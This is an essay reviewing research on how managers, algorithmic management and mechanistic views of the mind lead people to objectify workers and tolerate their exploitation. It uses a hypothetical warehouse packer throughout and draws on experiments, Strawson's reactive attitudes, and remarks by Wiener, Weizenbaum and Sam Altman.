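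About 450 people answered these questions in each of two samples. Schaerer and colleagues preregistered the second, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. People with power objectified their partner more than people who described an equal did, by 0.71 standard deviations in one sample and 0.67 in the other. People without power also objectified their partner more than that comparison group did, by 0.58 and 0.85. The two unequal groups didn't differ significantly from each other, and a third sample of 259 people gave similar results.

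Gruenfeld's finding about power holds up, but her explanation seems incomplete. Schaerer and colleagues think that unequal relationships make people on both sides more aware of what they want from each other. An employee may see a supervisor as a source of income, just as the supervisor sees the employee as a source of analysis. People who try to remember an equal at work may also tend to think of a friend, so the comparison would again depend partly on closeness. In Belmi and Schroeder's studies of daily life, people of higher rank didn't objectify others at work more than anyone else did, which gives little support to the idea that power plays a special role.

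Even if workers and managers see each other as tools, they aren't equally able to act on that view. Packer 214 may think of her manager only as someone who approves her wages, but she can't make him work faster.

Objectifying people may also help someone gain power. *Objectification at Work* (Zhang, 2022) reports two experiments and a survey of supervisors and their subordinates. In organizations where people accepted large differences in power, subordinates gave more power to a supervisor who objectified others, because they thought this was how a supervisor should behave. Such an organization could end up promoting the managers most inclined to see their staff as tools.

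### Repetitive work

The work itself can also affect how people see a worker, even when they have no power over the worker and nothing to gain. Baldissarri, Valtorta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by three of the team, Andrighetto, Baldissarri and Volpato. Participants watched a film of either a factory worker or an artisan. The factory worker repeatedly put a part into a welding machine, in time with it, while the artisan made a chair from start to finish. The researchers asked some participants to concentrate on the person and others on the activity.

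Participants who concentrated on the factory worker's activity saw the worker as more of an instrument and less human than those who concentrated on the person. Their focus made no difference to how they saw the artisan. The finding fits the warehouse well, because the manager's screen directs attention to packer 214's activity rather than to her as a person. It also suggests that making managers pay attention to the person would be a fairly easy remedy.

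Factory work differs from making chairs in many ways, so the researchers then tested some of its features separately. They described jobs as highly repetitive, split into small fragments or dependent on a machine. Any of these descriptions led participants to see the worker as more like an instrument and as having less of a mind. But objectification scores were low overall, perhaps because few people will openly say that a worker is like a tool.

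To get round this, Baldissarri, Valtorta and colleagues showed the same films to 68 students and measured how quickly they sorted pictures and words. The students were faster when they used one key for the factory worker and words such as "tool" and "machine", and another for the artisan and words such as "person", than when the pairs were reversed. Sorting speed is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. But the pictures came from the films, and a picture of a man beside a welding machine may make someone think of machines without making them see the man as a machine.

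The students also found the factory work more alienating. Those who thought it more repetitive and controlled tended to find it more alienating, and those who found it more alienating tended to objectify the worker more. The researchers take this to mean that repetitive, controlled work seems alienating to observers, which leads them to a lower view of the worker. Because the students only rated these things, objectifying the worker could also have made the work seem more alienating.

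It is harder to say whether the students had a distorted picture of the worker. They rated the factory worker's agency, or ability to plan and act, at 4.67 out of 7 and the artisan's at 5.18, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They had just watched the artisan plan and carry out a whole job, and the factory worker repeat a single movement for two minutes. They may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they saw, or they may have assumed that someone with a dull job is not very intelligent. Testing this would require knowing how well the factory worker could plan when the job called for it.

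### When software does the managing

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or pay workers. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 participants. People were less willing to help each other when algorithms took over management tasks. Granulo and colleagues concluded that this happened because algorithmic management led people to objectify others more.

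*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024) is the researchers' own account of a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics. Workers with algorithmic managers were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers adjusted for pay, job satisfaction and organization size. The difference was smaller among workers who regularly spent time with one another.

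Companies that use algorithms may differ from others in ways that a survey misses, so the researchers also ran an experiment with a German van-rental company. They paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans. An algorithm guided and evaluated a randomly chosen half of the workers, and a person did the same for the rest. Afterwards, the researchers asked the workers to advise others on writing slogans.

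Workers with the algorithmic manager gave about 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were just as good, so they hadn't simply stopped trying. This is some of the strongest evidence that management affects how people treat each other, because the researchers measured what workers did, not only what they said they would do. It is less clear that objectification explains the result. Workers who had received guidance from a person might have wanted to help someone else in turn, whether or not they saw their fellow workers as tools.

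In another study, participants read about a workplace where a human manager evaluated workers' performance or planned their schedules, either alone or with an algorithm. Using the algorithm made people less willing to help when the task was evaluating performance, even with a human manager involved, but not when it was planning schedules.

The difference between the tasks makes sense if evaluation reduces a person to a number. Software that schedules packer 214 to start at six treats her as someone with a shift to work, but software that scores her gives her a rank among the other packers. If the finding applies to warehouses, the other packers might become less willing to cover for her while her wrist heals. Scoring could then affect how packers see each other as well as how their manager sees them.

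### How people respond to being treated as tools

Psychologists have also studied whether people who are treated as tools start to see themselves that way, which is called self-objectification. In one experiment, 85 people did a mental task while an experimenter treated some of them as mere tools. In another, 147 people played proofreaders for an invented newspaper whose editors treated some of them this way. In both, those treated as tools came to see themselves as more like tools and less like human beings. They were also less engaged in the task and did it worse.

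If this happens in real jobs, an employer who cares only about output gets less of it by treating workers as tools. But people may also work less hard because they resent being treated badly, whatever they think of themselves. The researchers had a second measure of self-objectification, based on the mental states people attribute to themselves, but left it out of the main analysis because it had validity problems. The experiments were also short. After ten years of packing boxes, someone might be used to such treatment, or far more worn down by it than a participant would be after an hour in a laboratory.

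People may feel treated as things even when nobody is rude to them. According to HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds*, Choi Sungwoo and other researchers in Hong Kong and Macau ran three online experiments, with nearly 700 participants, comparing AI and human decisions about promotions and performance reviews. When AI decided, participants felt more strongly that the organization reduced them to data. They were also less committed to it, more eager to leave and more inclined to retaliate.

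People can feel reduced to data without being mistreated. For example, an AI system might give someone a promotion that a prejudiced manager would have refused. Choi recommends using AI only to inform decisions that people make, and expects this to remove much of the problem. But Granulo and colleagues found that human managers who used algorithms to evaluate workers still made people less willing to help.

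People may also judge imagined AI managers more harshly than real ones. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 488 people in the UK for *Toward human-centered AI management* (2024), and 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Dong and colleagues suspect that such answers are too negative, because people underestimate how well they adapt to change and have mostly read bad news about AI managers. Answers from people who already work under AI managers may be too positive, since workers who fear for their jobs could hide complaints.

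They therefore ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. They told 504 workers that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken a 15-minute personality test seriously, and pay them a $1.30 bonus if so. The workers learned the verdict the next day, and the researchers deliberately made half of the verdicts wrong.

The workers took the test equally seriously under both managers. The results for seriousness were about 26 times as likely if the type of manager made no difference as if it did. Workers' motivation and willingness to do a similar task again didn't differ either. Serious workers who lost their bonus thought this was unfair, but they didn't think it more unfair when the algorithm was responsible.

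Dong and colleagues' findings don't contradict those of Granulo and colleagues, who also found that workers did the task itself equally well. Dong and colleagues didn't measure objectification or willingness to help. But their findings raise doubts about how far the Hong Kong results apply to small online jobs, where the human alternative was a researcher the workers never met. People may care much more about who makes a decision when it affects their career than when it affects $1.30.

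Workers' indifference to an AI manager can lower their pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people worked on repeated tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to AI evaluations than to human ones. An employer could therefore use AI to pay people less without provoking anger that might otherwise have prevented the cut.

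## What follows from describing people as machines

A neuroscientist may describe packer 214's brain as a computer that turns signals from her eyes into movements of her hands. The warehouse manager thinks of her as a system that turns instructions into packed boxes. These descriptions sound alike, but people who talk this way could mean any of three things:

- People are physical mechanisms, so everything a person thinks and does results from physical processes.
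- Human minds work like computers, by taking in, storing and processing information.
- People matter only for what they produce.

Only the claim about why people matter is objectifying, because it is the output view stated as a principle. The other two claims are about how people work, and someone can accept both without thinking less of anyone. A surgeon may believe that the pain in packer 214's wrist is only activity in her nerves and brain, and still get up at night to treat it. An employer who believes that every packer has an immortal soul may care only about their packing rates.

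To conclude that people matter only for their output because they are physical, one needs another premise, such as that nothing physical can matter for its own sake. But that premise would apply as much to a warehouse's manager and customers as to its packers. If none of them mattered for their own sake, it would be hard to explain why anyone should want the boxes packed.

The word "machine" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In everyday speech, a machine is something that people built for a purpose, that feels nothing, and that its owner can scrap. Mechanistic dehumanization likens people to machines of roughly this kind. A scientist who calls the body a machine usually means only that its parts work according to physical laws, which is true of people with feelings as well as of dishwashers.

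Comparing minds with computers does not imply that people lack feelings, though it may seem more dangerous because most people think computers have none. Two things can process information in similar ways and differ in other respects. If the brain really is a computer, then at least one kind of computer feels pain, since people do.

Some researchers think the brain is literally a computer, and *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) defends that view. In *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021), the neuroscientist Alexis Baria and the education researcher Keith Cross describe the usual argument, which is that brains and laptops both fit an abstract mathematical definition of a computer, not that brains are laptops. Baria and Cross reply that a literally true statement can still mislead people. For example, a gun is a hole-puncher in the sense that it puts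 holes in things, but an institution that advertised guns that way would have little reason to complain if people used them to punch holes in paper.

### Wiener's and Weizenbaum's warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and readily compared people with machines. Yet he devoted the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) to protesting what he called the "inhuman use of human beings". According to Steve Heims, who wrote an introduction to a later edition, Wiener had in mind organizations in which all orders come from above and none go back up.

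Wiener wrote that when an organization uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. He used the comparison to criticize how organizations treat people. Someone who complains of being a cog makes the same criticism, and nobody would accuse them of objectifying themselves.

Wiener also called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and thought that anyone competing with it would have to accept the conditions of slaves. This argument, like the earlier one about replaceable workers, would hold even if every factory owner respected their workers.

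But Wiener thought that attitudes mattered too. In a 1949 essay that the journalist John Markoff later described in the *New York Times*, he predicted that new machines could leave routine factory workers not worth hiring at any price. He wrote that if these machines were combined with the way factories already valued human beings, the result would be "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". A society that valued people for more than their factory work could support them or shorten everyone's hours. Wiener himself hoped that the end of repetitive jobs might give people more leisure. He became less pessimistic after meeting business managers who took the dangers seriously.

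Heims worried that others would adopt Wiener's comparisons without his humane philosophy. Cybernetics largely left out what it is like to be alive, and treated feelings mainly as information that helps an organism survive. An engineer who learned only the technical part might study what people do without ever considering how they feel. This would be an omission, like the manager's failure to think about pain he knows is real, and the theory doesn't imply it.

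The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum became alarmed after he wrote Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's conversation. Many users became convinced that it could feel empathy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers had strengthened a mechanistic view of people that was already growing. According to the writer Nicholas Carr, on the website Edge, Weizenbaum argued that computers impose this view on their users and that it can crowd out more human views.

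According to a University of St Andrews lecture on the book, Weizenbaum objected to some uses of AI rather than arguing that it was impossible. He also objected to what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", roughly the habit of turning every question into one about the best means to an end. In one of his examples, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not oppose it on moral grounds, but proposed laying landmines over wide areas instead.

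Those scientists could have thought of the Vietnamese as fully human and still have treated the war as a technical problem. Weizenbaum's example therefore supports his worry about purely technical thinking better than the idea that seeing people as machines is to blame.

### Whether the computer metaphor does harm

Baria and Cross call the comparison between brains and computers the "Computational Metaphor". They observe that people apply it in both directions, perhaps partly because "computer" originally meant a person who did calculations. People say that they can't process something or lack the bandwidth for it, and that a laptop is asleep or has plenty of memory. In their view, the metaphor understates the complexity of the human mind and overstates the wisdom of computers.

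In 1985, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that people who talked about machines as if they were human also ended up talking about humans as if they were machines. His evidence was the literature on computer-assisted teaching, which he thought reduced education to something like training Pavlov's dog.

Words that apply to both people and machines are one way this could happen. Baria and Cross quote Earl MacCormac's 1984 discussion of the word "belief". If a computer's belief is only a disposition to act in a certain way, someone who hears that humans and computers both have beliefs may conclude that human beliefs are only dispositions too. Similarly, a manager whose software labels both a slow packer and a jammed conveyor belt "underperforming" might start looking for the same kind of remedy for both.

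Baria and Cross worry most about people trusting AI too much. When Stanford's medical centre gave administrators COVID-19 vaccines before front-line staff, it blamed an algorithm, and protesters directed their anger at the algorithm. It was a fairly simple formula designed by a few people. Baria and Cross wonder whether staff would have felt more able to challenge the decision if the hospital had called the algorithm a formula. A warehouse manager could likewise avoid an argument about packer 214's warning by telling her that the system had issued it. That would make mistreatment easier to get away with, regardless of what anyone thought of packers.

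Baria and Cross also cite experiments in which changing a metaphor, such as calling crime a virus instead of a beast, changed people's attitudes. The experiments make it plausible that comparing brains with computers has some effect, but none of them tested that comparison. Baria and Cross don't claim to have shown that neuroscientists treat their colleagues worse than other scientists do.

They acknowledge that the metaphor has inspired useful tools and may still be the best one for some research. Paul Cisek, another neuroscientist they quote, suggests how to use such a description without being misled by it. A car converts chemical energy into kinetic energy, and someone could build a whole science of cars on this fact, but they would not understand the steering wheel until they learned that cars exist to take people places. A science of the mind can likewise be accurate and still leave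 out most of what matters about a person. People can accept the science and still respect the person, as long as they don't assume the science covers everything that matters.

### Engaging with people and managing them

The philosopher Peter Strawson gave a deeper reason to think that a mechanistic science of mind is compatible with respect. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), he asked what would happen if people came to accept determinism, roughly the theory that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people do. Some philosophers feared that nobody could then justly blame or thank anyone.

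Strawson began with how much people care about each other's intentions. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which Strawson called reactive attitudes, are responses to the good or ill will that others show us. They belong to what he called the participant attitude, in which we deal with someone as a fellow participant in a relationship.

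The alternative is the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to another person can fight or negotiate with him, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

Excuses show how the two attitudes differ. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are reasons to stop resenting an injury while still seeing the person who caused it as responsible for what he does. "He's only a child" is a reason to stop seeing him as fully responsible. If packer 214 tells her manager that she has hurt her wrist, she is giving the first kind of excuse. She wants him to know that her low rate doesn't show a lack of effort. A manager who only adjusts the forecast for her station may reach the right number,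 but he hasn't responded to her as a responsible person.

Strawson thought the objective attitude is sometimes right. He thought it was the only civilized response to someone so severely deranged that ordinary relationships with them are impossible, and that people naturally take it, to some extent, towards very young children. People can also take it for a while towards normal adults, to escape the strains of involvement, to help them make policy, or out of curiosity. A planner who works out how crowds leave a burning building is thinking about people objectively without wronging them. In medicine, thinking about a body mechanically can help the patient.

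The objective attitude is broader than the output view. Strawson noted that people may handle others in their own interests, in society's, or in the interests of those they handle. A planner can treat a crowd as something to manage because every person in it matters, whereas a manager with the output view manages people only for the sake of what they produce.

Strawson then argued that determinism wouldn't force anyone to take the objective attitude all the time. People take it towards a deranged man because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because they think his behaviour was determined, since determinism, if true, applies to everyone's behaviour. No theory about all human beings could show that everyone is abnormal in this way. Strawson also thought people were too committed to relationships to give them up because of a theory. If they could choose, he thought, the rational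 choice would depend on what they would gain or lose, not on whether determinism was true.

The claim that people are physical mechanisms is equally true or false of everybody, so it can't be a reason to treat packers differently from managers. A manager who accepts the claim and then stops listening to packers must have some other reason.

Strawson may have relied too much on what people find natural. The philosopher Tamler Sommers agrees with him that denying people's moral responsibility would require a permanently objective attitude, but argues that this would be far more acceptable than Strawson feared. Pity and some kinds of love would survive, so a person who never blamed or resented anyone might treat others rather well. If Sommers is right, even someone who concluded that people aren't morally responsible wouldn't have to start using them.

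### The energy it takes to "train a human"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared people with AI systems in an interview at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reports that when Altman was asked about ChatGPT's water use, he called the claim that it uses gallons per query "totally insane". He thought electricity use was a fair concern, and said that the world needed to move quickly towards nuclear, wind or solar power.

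But he objected to how people compare the energy use of AI and humans. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, and some of the audience laughed. He said it takes about 20 years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, "before you get smart". He also counted the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who had ever lived. He thought a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained AI and a person each need to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up by this measure.

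The arithmetic is plausible. In June 2025, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, though that figure predates later models and some queries use much more. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, so 0.34 watt-hours would keep a person going for about 12 seconds, which is less time than most people need to answer a difficult question.

However, a person uses nearly the same energy whether or not they answer the question. Asking ChatGPT instead of an employee would save 100 watts only if the employee could be switched off when nobody needed an answer. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much energy society would save by using AI, even if it is accurate about each answer.

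A critic could hear a worse meaning in Altman's remark, because calling childhood "training" makes it sound like a production cost, as though parents fed their children to get answers out of them 20 years later. A child's dinner is part of her life, and her parents would owe it to her even if she never became smart. If Altman meant that growing up is worthwhile only for the answers it leads to, he was expressing the output view.

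Altman was answering a question about electricity, and he compared people and AI by the energy they use to answer questions. Economists do much the same when they treat workers as perfect substitutes in a calculation. AI's lower energy use per answer doesn't imply that people are worth less than AI, just as a bicycle's lower energy use per mile doesn't imply that cyclists are worth more than drivers. To conclude that people are worth less, someone would also have to assume that their worth depends on how efficiently they answer questions, which Altman did not say.

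The remark could still matter if hearing it made people think of others as expensive equipment. Experiments could test whether such comparisons have this effect.

### Humanlike machines and harsh policies

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, ran five preregistered experiments on whether people treat others worse after seeing a machine that seems to have feelings. They reasoned that people who see a mind in a machine will start to put it in the same category as humans. Since the machine still seems to have less of a mind than a person does, grouping it with humans may lower their view of what humans are like. Similarly, thinking about one politician involved in a scandal can reduce people's trust in politicians generally.

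The first experiment had 195 participants. Some watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, dancing, and others watched it doing parkour. All of them read the same description of it as a rescue robot. Then, in what seemed to be a separate survey, they rated three policies that a company might adopt: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse workers wear wristbands that tracked, timed and guided every movement.

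Participants who had seen the robot dance supported these policies about 0.4 standard deviations more. The difference for the wristband alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Average support after the dance was still only 3.04 on a seven-point scale, so most of these people were less opposed to the policies but not in favour of them. Their general opinion of humans did not change.

Participants also saw the dancing robot as having more of a mind, and Kim and McGill's analysis suggested that this explained the difference in support. But they asked about the robot's mind only after participants had rated the policies, so the analysis can't establish whether the perception of mind came before the support. Because everyone saw one robot or the other, the experiment also doesn't show whether dancing increased support for the policies or parkour reduced it.

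The other experiments involved different machines and measures. "Dehumanization" in the table is the average of eight ratings of people in general, such as whether they are "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Emotional or clever machine | Comparison | Outcome | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing robot | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh policies, 1 to 7 | 3.04 against 2.64 | 0.38 |
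| Dancing robot with ordinary abilities | Parkour robot with ordinary abilities | Dehumanization, 1 to 7 | 3.32 against 2.99 | 0.32 |
| Dancing robot with superhuman vision | Parkour robot with superhuman vision | Dehumanization, 1 to 7 | 2.83 against 3.16 | −0.37 |
| Program that responds to emotions | Simple survey program | Dehumanization, 1 to 7 | 3.12 against 2.86 | 0.21 |
| Program that makes medical diagnoses | Simple survey program | Dehumanization, 1 to 7 | 2.92 against 2.86 | No clear difference |

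In the experiment with superhuman vision, some of the 451 participants read that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal images. Those participants saw other people as more human if they had watched the robot dance than if they had watched it do parkour. Kim and McGill think that these abilities made the robot so unlike a person that participants used it as a contrast, much as people feel less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. If participants had dehumanized others because the robot made humans look inferior, the more powerful robot should have increased the dehumanization. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants had put the robot in a different category, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

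The 651 people who read about the medical programs thought the diagnostic program was better at thinking and planning than the survey program, but not that it felt more. Reading about it didn't lead them to dehumanize people noticeably more. Reading about the program that responded to emotions did, though the effect was clear only for mechanistic dehumanization. Purely cognitive ability may still have a small effect, but the result suggests that software that merely does a worker's job as well as she does won't make her seem less human, although it may make her easier to replace.

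Kim and McGill also tested a choice with real consequences. They gave 280 people an article about AI that either described its emotional abilities as astonishing or stressed that it couldn't really feel. Those who read about emotional AI rated AI as 14 points more human on a 100-point scale, and an ordinary person as 6 points less human (0.27 standard deviations). All of them then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which $25 gift card they would like if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotional AI, 65% chose Amazon's card, compared with 52% of the others, who more often preferred Costco's.

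This could mean that they cared less about the warehouse workers, but an enthusiastic article about AI might also make a technology company more attractive. In the last experiment, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service and could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human staff. When the assistant adapted to customers' emotions, 37% donated, compared with 50% when it only summarized customers' details. Participants may have thought less of the staff, or they may have thought that staff with an assistant that adapted to emotions would face fewer upset customers.

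Each of these alternatives fits one experiment, whereas Kim and McGill's explanation fits all five. However, several of the main results only just reached statistical significance, so replications would be useful. The experiments also measured attitudes and choices within minutes of people seeing the machine. Someone who talks to an emotional chatbot every day might get used to it, or might slowly come to expect less of people.

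All five experiments made machines seem like humans rather than describing humans as machines. They therefore give some support to Dijkstra's warning that how people think about machines can affect how they think about each other, but they don't show that a neuroscience lecture or Altman's remark about food would have the same effect. To test that, researchers could have some participants read that the brain is a computer and others read about the brain without the comparison, then ask both groups about the shakes, capsule rooms and wristbands.

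### Biological explanations and belief in free will

Research on psychiatry comes closer to this test. In 2014, Matthew Lebowitz and Woo-kyoung Ahn gave clinicians descriptions of patients with mental disorders, with either a biological or a psychosocial explanation of the symptoms. Clinicians reported less empathy when the explanation was biological, though one might have expected more. *Languaging psychopathology* notes that this pattern held across a series of studies. According to *The role of the communicated treatment rationale on treatment outcome*, the biological explanation also led clinicians to expect less from psychotherapy and more from medication. That inference may be sensible, but the loss of empathy is harder to justify, since a patient's distress is the same whatever caused it.

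Biological explanations can have good effects too. *Q: Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing?* describes a meta-analysis by Kvaale and colleagues of how such explanations affect the stigma of mental disorders. They reduced blame, but made people more pessimistic about recovery and more inclined to think that people with these disorders are dangerous. This looks much like a move to Strawson's objective attitude, in which people feel less resentment but may still feel fear.

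These findings show that describing people mechanically can change how others feel about them. But the clinicians read about the biology of a disorder that only some people have. One proposed explanation for their reduced empathy is that such descriptions make patients seem different in kind from everyone else. Telling clinicians that all minds are physical, including their own, would not single anyone out. The studies also relied on written descriptions, so they don't show whether clinicians who reported less empathy would treat a real patient worse.

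*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, reports a well-known experiment on how people behave after reading that nobody has free will. Thirty students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. Some read a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, and others read one that didn't mention free will. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer that would reveal each answer unless they pressed a key. Those who had read that free will is an illusion pressed the key less often, and so saw more of the answers. In a second experiment, people who read statements denying free will paid themselves more for a test they had marked in private.

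These results seemed to show that believing in a mechanical world makes people behave worse, but other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce them. In 2020, Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported little success in five studies with between 162 and 982 participants each. They concluded that people's beliefs about free will are harder to change than earlier researchers had assumed, and less consistently linked to immoral behaviour. Even a reliable effect would have concerned people's own honesty more than their view of others, since a student who peeks at an answer isn't treating anybody as a tool. The failures are roughly what Strawson would have expected, because he doubted that a general theory could do much to change how people live with one another.

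## Whether seeing workers as machine-like makes exploitation acceptable

A clinician who feels less empathy after reading about the biology of a patient's disorder may still treat the patient well. Showing that a mechanical view of people leads to mistreatment requires evidence that it changes how people treat others, or at least what they find acceptable. Stanley and Kay (2024) looked for such evidence about work in *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation*, which reports eight main studies and two supplementary ones, with 5,923 participants in all.

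In five of the studies, participants were less opposed to the exploitation of workers who seemed machine-like, with little emotion or warmth, than to the exploitation of other workers. This held for different jobs and kinds of exploitation, and whatever the worker's apparent race or gender, so a stereotype about one group or occupation is unlikely to explain it.

Suppose the warehouse manager wants someone to work an unpaid shift on Sunday and could ask either of two packers with the same contract. One laughs a lot, complains about the music and worries about her son's exams. The other is calm, says little and never seems pleased or upset. Stanley and Kay's finding suggests that onlookers would object less if the manager chose the quiet one.

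People can become less opposed to exploitation without approving of it. Someone who moves from strongly opposing the unpaid shift to just opposing it would count towards the finding, but might still complain to the manager. The change matters most when people are already close to tolerating the demand.

### Seeming able to take it

Participants also thought machine-like workers could better endure experiences that usually cause suffering and hardship. In three of the studies, this belief statistically explained why they objected less. In the illustration, onlookers would object less to the quiet packer's unpaid Sunday because they think it is less of a hardship for her.

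Stanley and Kay tested three other explanations and found evidence against all of them. Participants might have thought machine-like workers were more competent, and so wanted them to do more of the work. They might have thought such workers were more dependable, and so the natural people to ask for extra hours. Or they might have found them less likeable, and so cared less about them. The first explanation is plausible because a mechanical manner can be an advantage. *Employees as Machines* (Wi and Kim, 2024) cites research in which customers making embarrassing purchases reacted better to a machine-like employee.

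The result for likeability is especially useful, because a low rating for humanity can sometimes reflect nothing more than dislike.

If the endurance explanation is right, people may accept exploitation without caring any less about suffering. An onlooker could care equally about every packer's pain and still prefer to have the quiet one work on Sunday, because he expects her to suffer less. Any mistake he is making is about how she feels, so telling him that she dreads Sundays might be enough to change his mind.

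But a person's ability to endure a demand is only part of what makes it fair. Suppose the quiet packer really does find long shifts easy. She has still worked eight hours without pay, and the warehouse owes her the same wage as anyone else. Her toughness might be a good reason to give her the heavier boxes, if she agrees and gets paid for it, but it does not justify paying her less.

The evidence for the endurance explanation comes from mediation analysis. Researchers measure a belief that might connect a cause to its effect, then calculate how much of the effect remains after adjusting for the belief. If little remains, the belief may be the connection. But researchers can only choose which description of a worker each participant reads, not what the participant concludes from it. Someone who already finds the unpaid shift acceptable may decide afterwards that the packer can cope. Someone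 who feels little sympathy for her may both accept the shift and fail to imagine her getting tired. In either case, the analysis could give the same result even though the belief about endurance did not lead the participant to accept the shift.

Measuring competence, dependability and likeability makes the endurance explanation more credible, but only against those three alternatives. A stronger test would directly change what participants believe about the quiet packer's endurance. Researchers could tell half of them that she finds long shifts as exhausting as everyone else does, while keeping her manner the same. If those participants objected as much as they would for the livelier packer, that would be strong evidence that endurance matters.

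### Why animal-like workers don't seem exploitable in the same way

Stanley and Kay found no such link for animalistic dehumanization. Participants did not become more tolerant of exploitation when a worker seemed to lack self-control, rationality and civility.

This is a little surprising, since people have worked oxen and horses hard for thousands of years. One possible explanation is that people think animals feel more than robots do, so a worker who seems like an animal may still seem able to suffer. This fits the endurance explanation, though Stanley and Kay's results don't establish it.

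The difference between the two forms also makes it less likely that any unflattering description would have produced the main result, since calling a worker uncivilized and irrational is at least as insulting as calling her cold. The worker's apparent lack of feeling, rather than the insult, seems to make people more tolerant of exploitation, and the output view also leaves out workers' feelings.

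Flattering descriptions can have a similar effect. In earlier experiments by Stanley and two other researchers, managers gave more unpaid work and extra tasks to a loyal worker than to one who was fair, honest or disloyal, according to Duke University's *Managers Exploit Loyal Workers Over Less Committed Colleagues*. *The consequences of heroization for exploitation* (2024), also by Stanley and Kay, reports nine preregistered studies of the word "hero", which people often apply to nurses, teachers and soldiers. The label changed what people believed about these workers' motives, which made them more vulnerable to exploitation.

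Seeing a worker as loyal, heroic or machine-like could, for different reasons, make a demand seem less of an imposition, because a loyal worker seems willing to meet it, a heroic one seems called to meet it, and a machine-like one seems barely affected by it. If so, a manager who stops seeing the packers as machines and starts seeing them as heroes may still ask them to work unpaid on Sundays.

### Harming people for gain

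A manager who exploits a packer usually wants something from her and has no wish to hurt her. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argued that whether dehumanization plays a part in violence depends greatly on the motive. They call violence instrumental when people knowingly harm someone to achieve another goal, and moral when they harm someone because they think the victim deserves it.

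Rai and colleagues predicted that seeing less of a mind in people would make instrumental violence easier, but not moral violence. They reasoned that a man who wants revenge wants his enemy to suffer and to understand why, so the enemy must be able to think and feel. A robber wants only money, and thinking about the victim's fear might make him hesitate, so it helps him to ignore it.

The prediction matters for the output view because exploitation is harm for gain. The warehouse manager doesn't resent packer 214 and gains nothing from her pain itself. If Rai and colleagues are right, seeing workers as machine-like could make someone like him treat them worse.

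In the first study, conducted online, some of the 187 American participants said how much they approved of buying goods made in sweatshops and of experimenting on animals. The others said how much they approved of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. All of them then rated how capable the victims were of planning, suffering, love and compassion, and anger and hatred. People who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (a correlation of −0.39). The correlation for murderers and enemy soldiers was close to zero (−0.01).

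Sweatshop labour is the closest of these practices to warehouse work, but the figure of −0.39 combines it with animal experiments. People differ greatly in how much of a mind they think a mouse has, so some of the correlation may come from their views about animals. The study also can't show whether seeing less of a mind in others leads people to accept these practices or the reverse. Someone who likes cheap clothes might come to believe that the people who sew them feel less, because that belief is convenient.

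In a later experiment, Rai and colleagues varied how they described a potential victim. They asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined getting $2 million for it, while others were told that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. For half of the participants, the stranger was simply "a man". The rest read that he was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair and brown eyes who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The table shows how willing participants were to break his thumb, on a scale from 1 to 7.

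| Reason for breaking his thumb | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

Knowing about John made people about a third of a standard deviation less willing to hurt him for money, but it made almost no difference to their willingness to punish him.

Rai and colleagues called "a man" the dehumanizing description, but it doesn't insult the stranger or compare him to a machine. It only leaves things out, much as the manager's screen does. We may therefore learn more about the warehouse from this experiment than from studies of slurs. But John was given a name, an age, a face and a personality, and any of these might have protected him. He may have seemed like a particular individual, whether or not he seemed more human.

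The money also affected people's answers. Even for John, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Knowing more about the victim made people less willing to take the $2 million, but many were still fairly willing.

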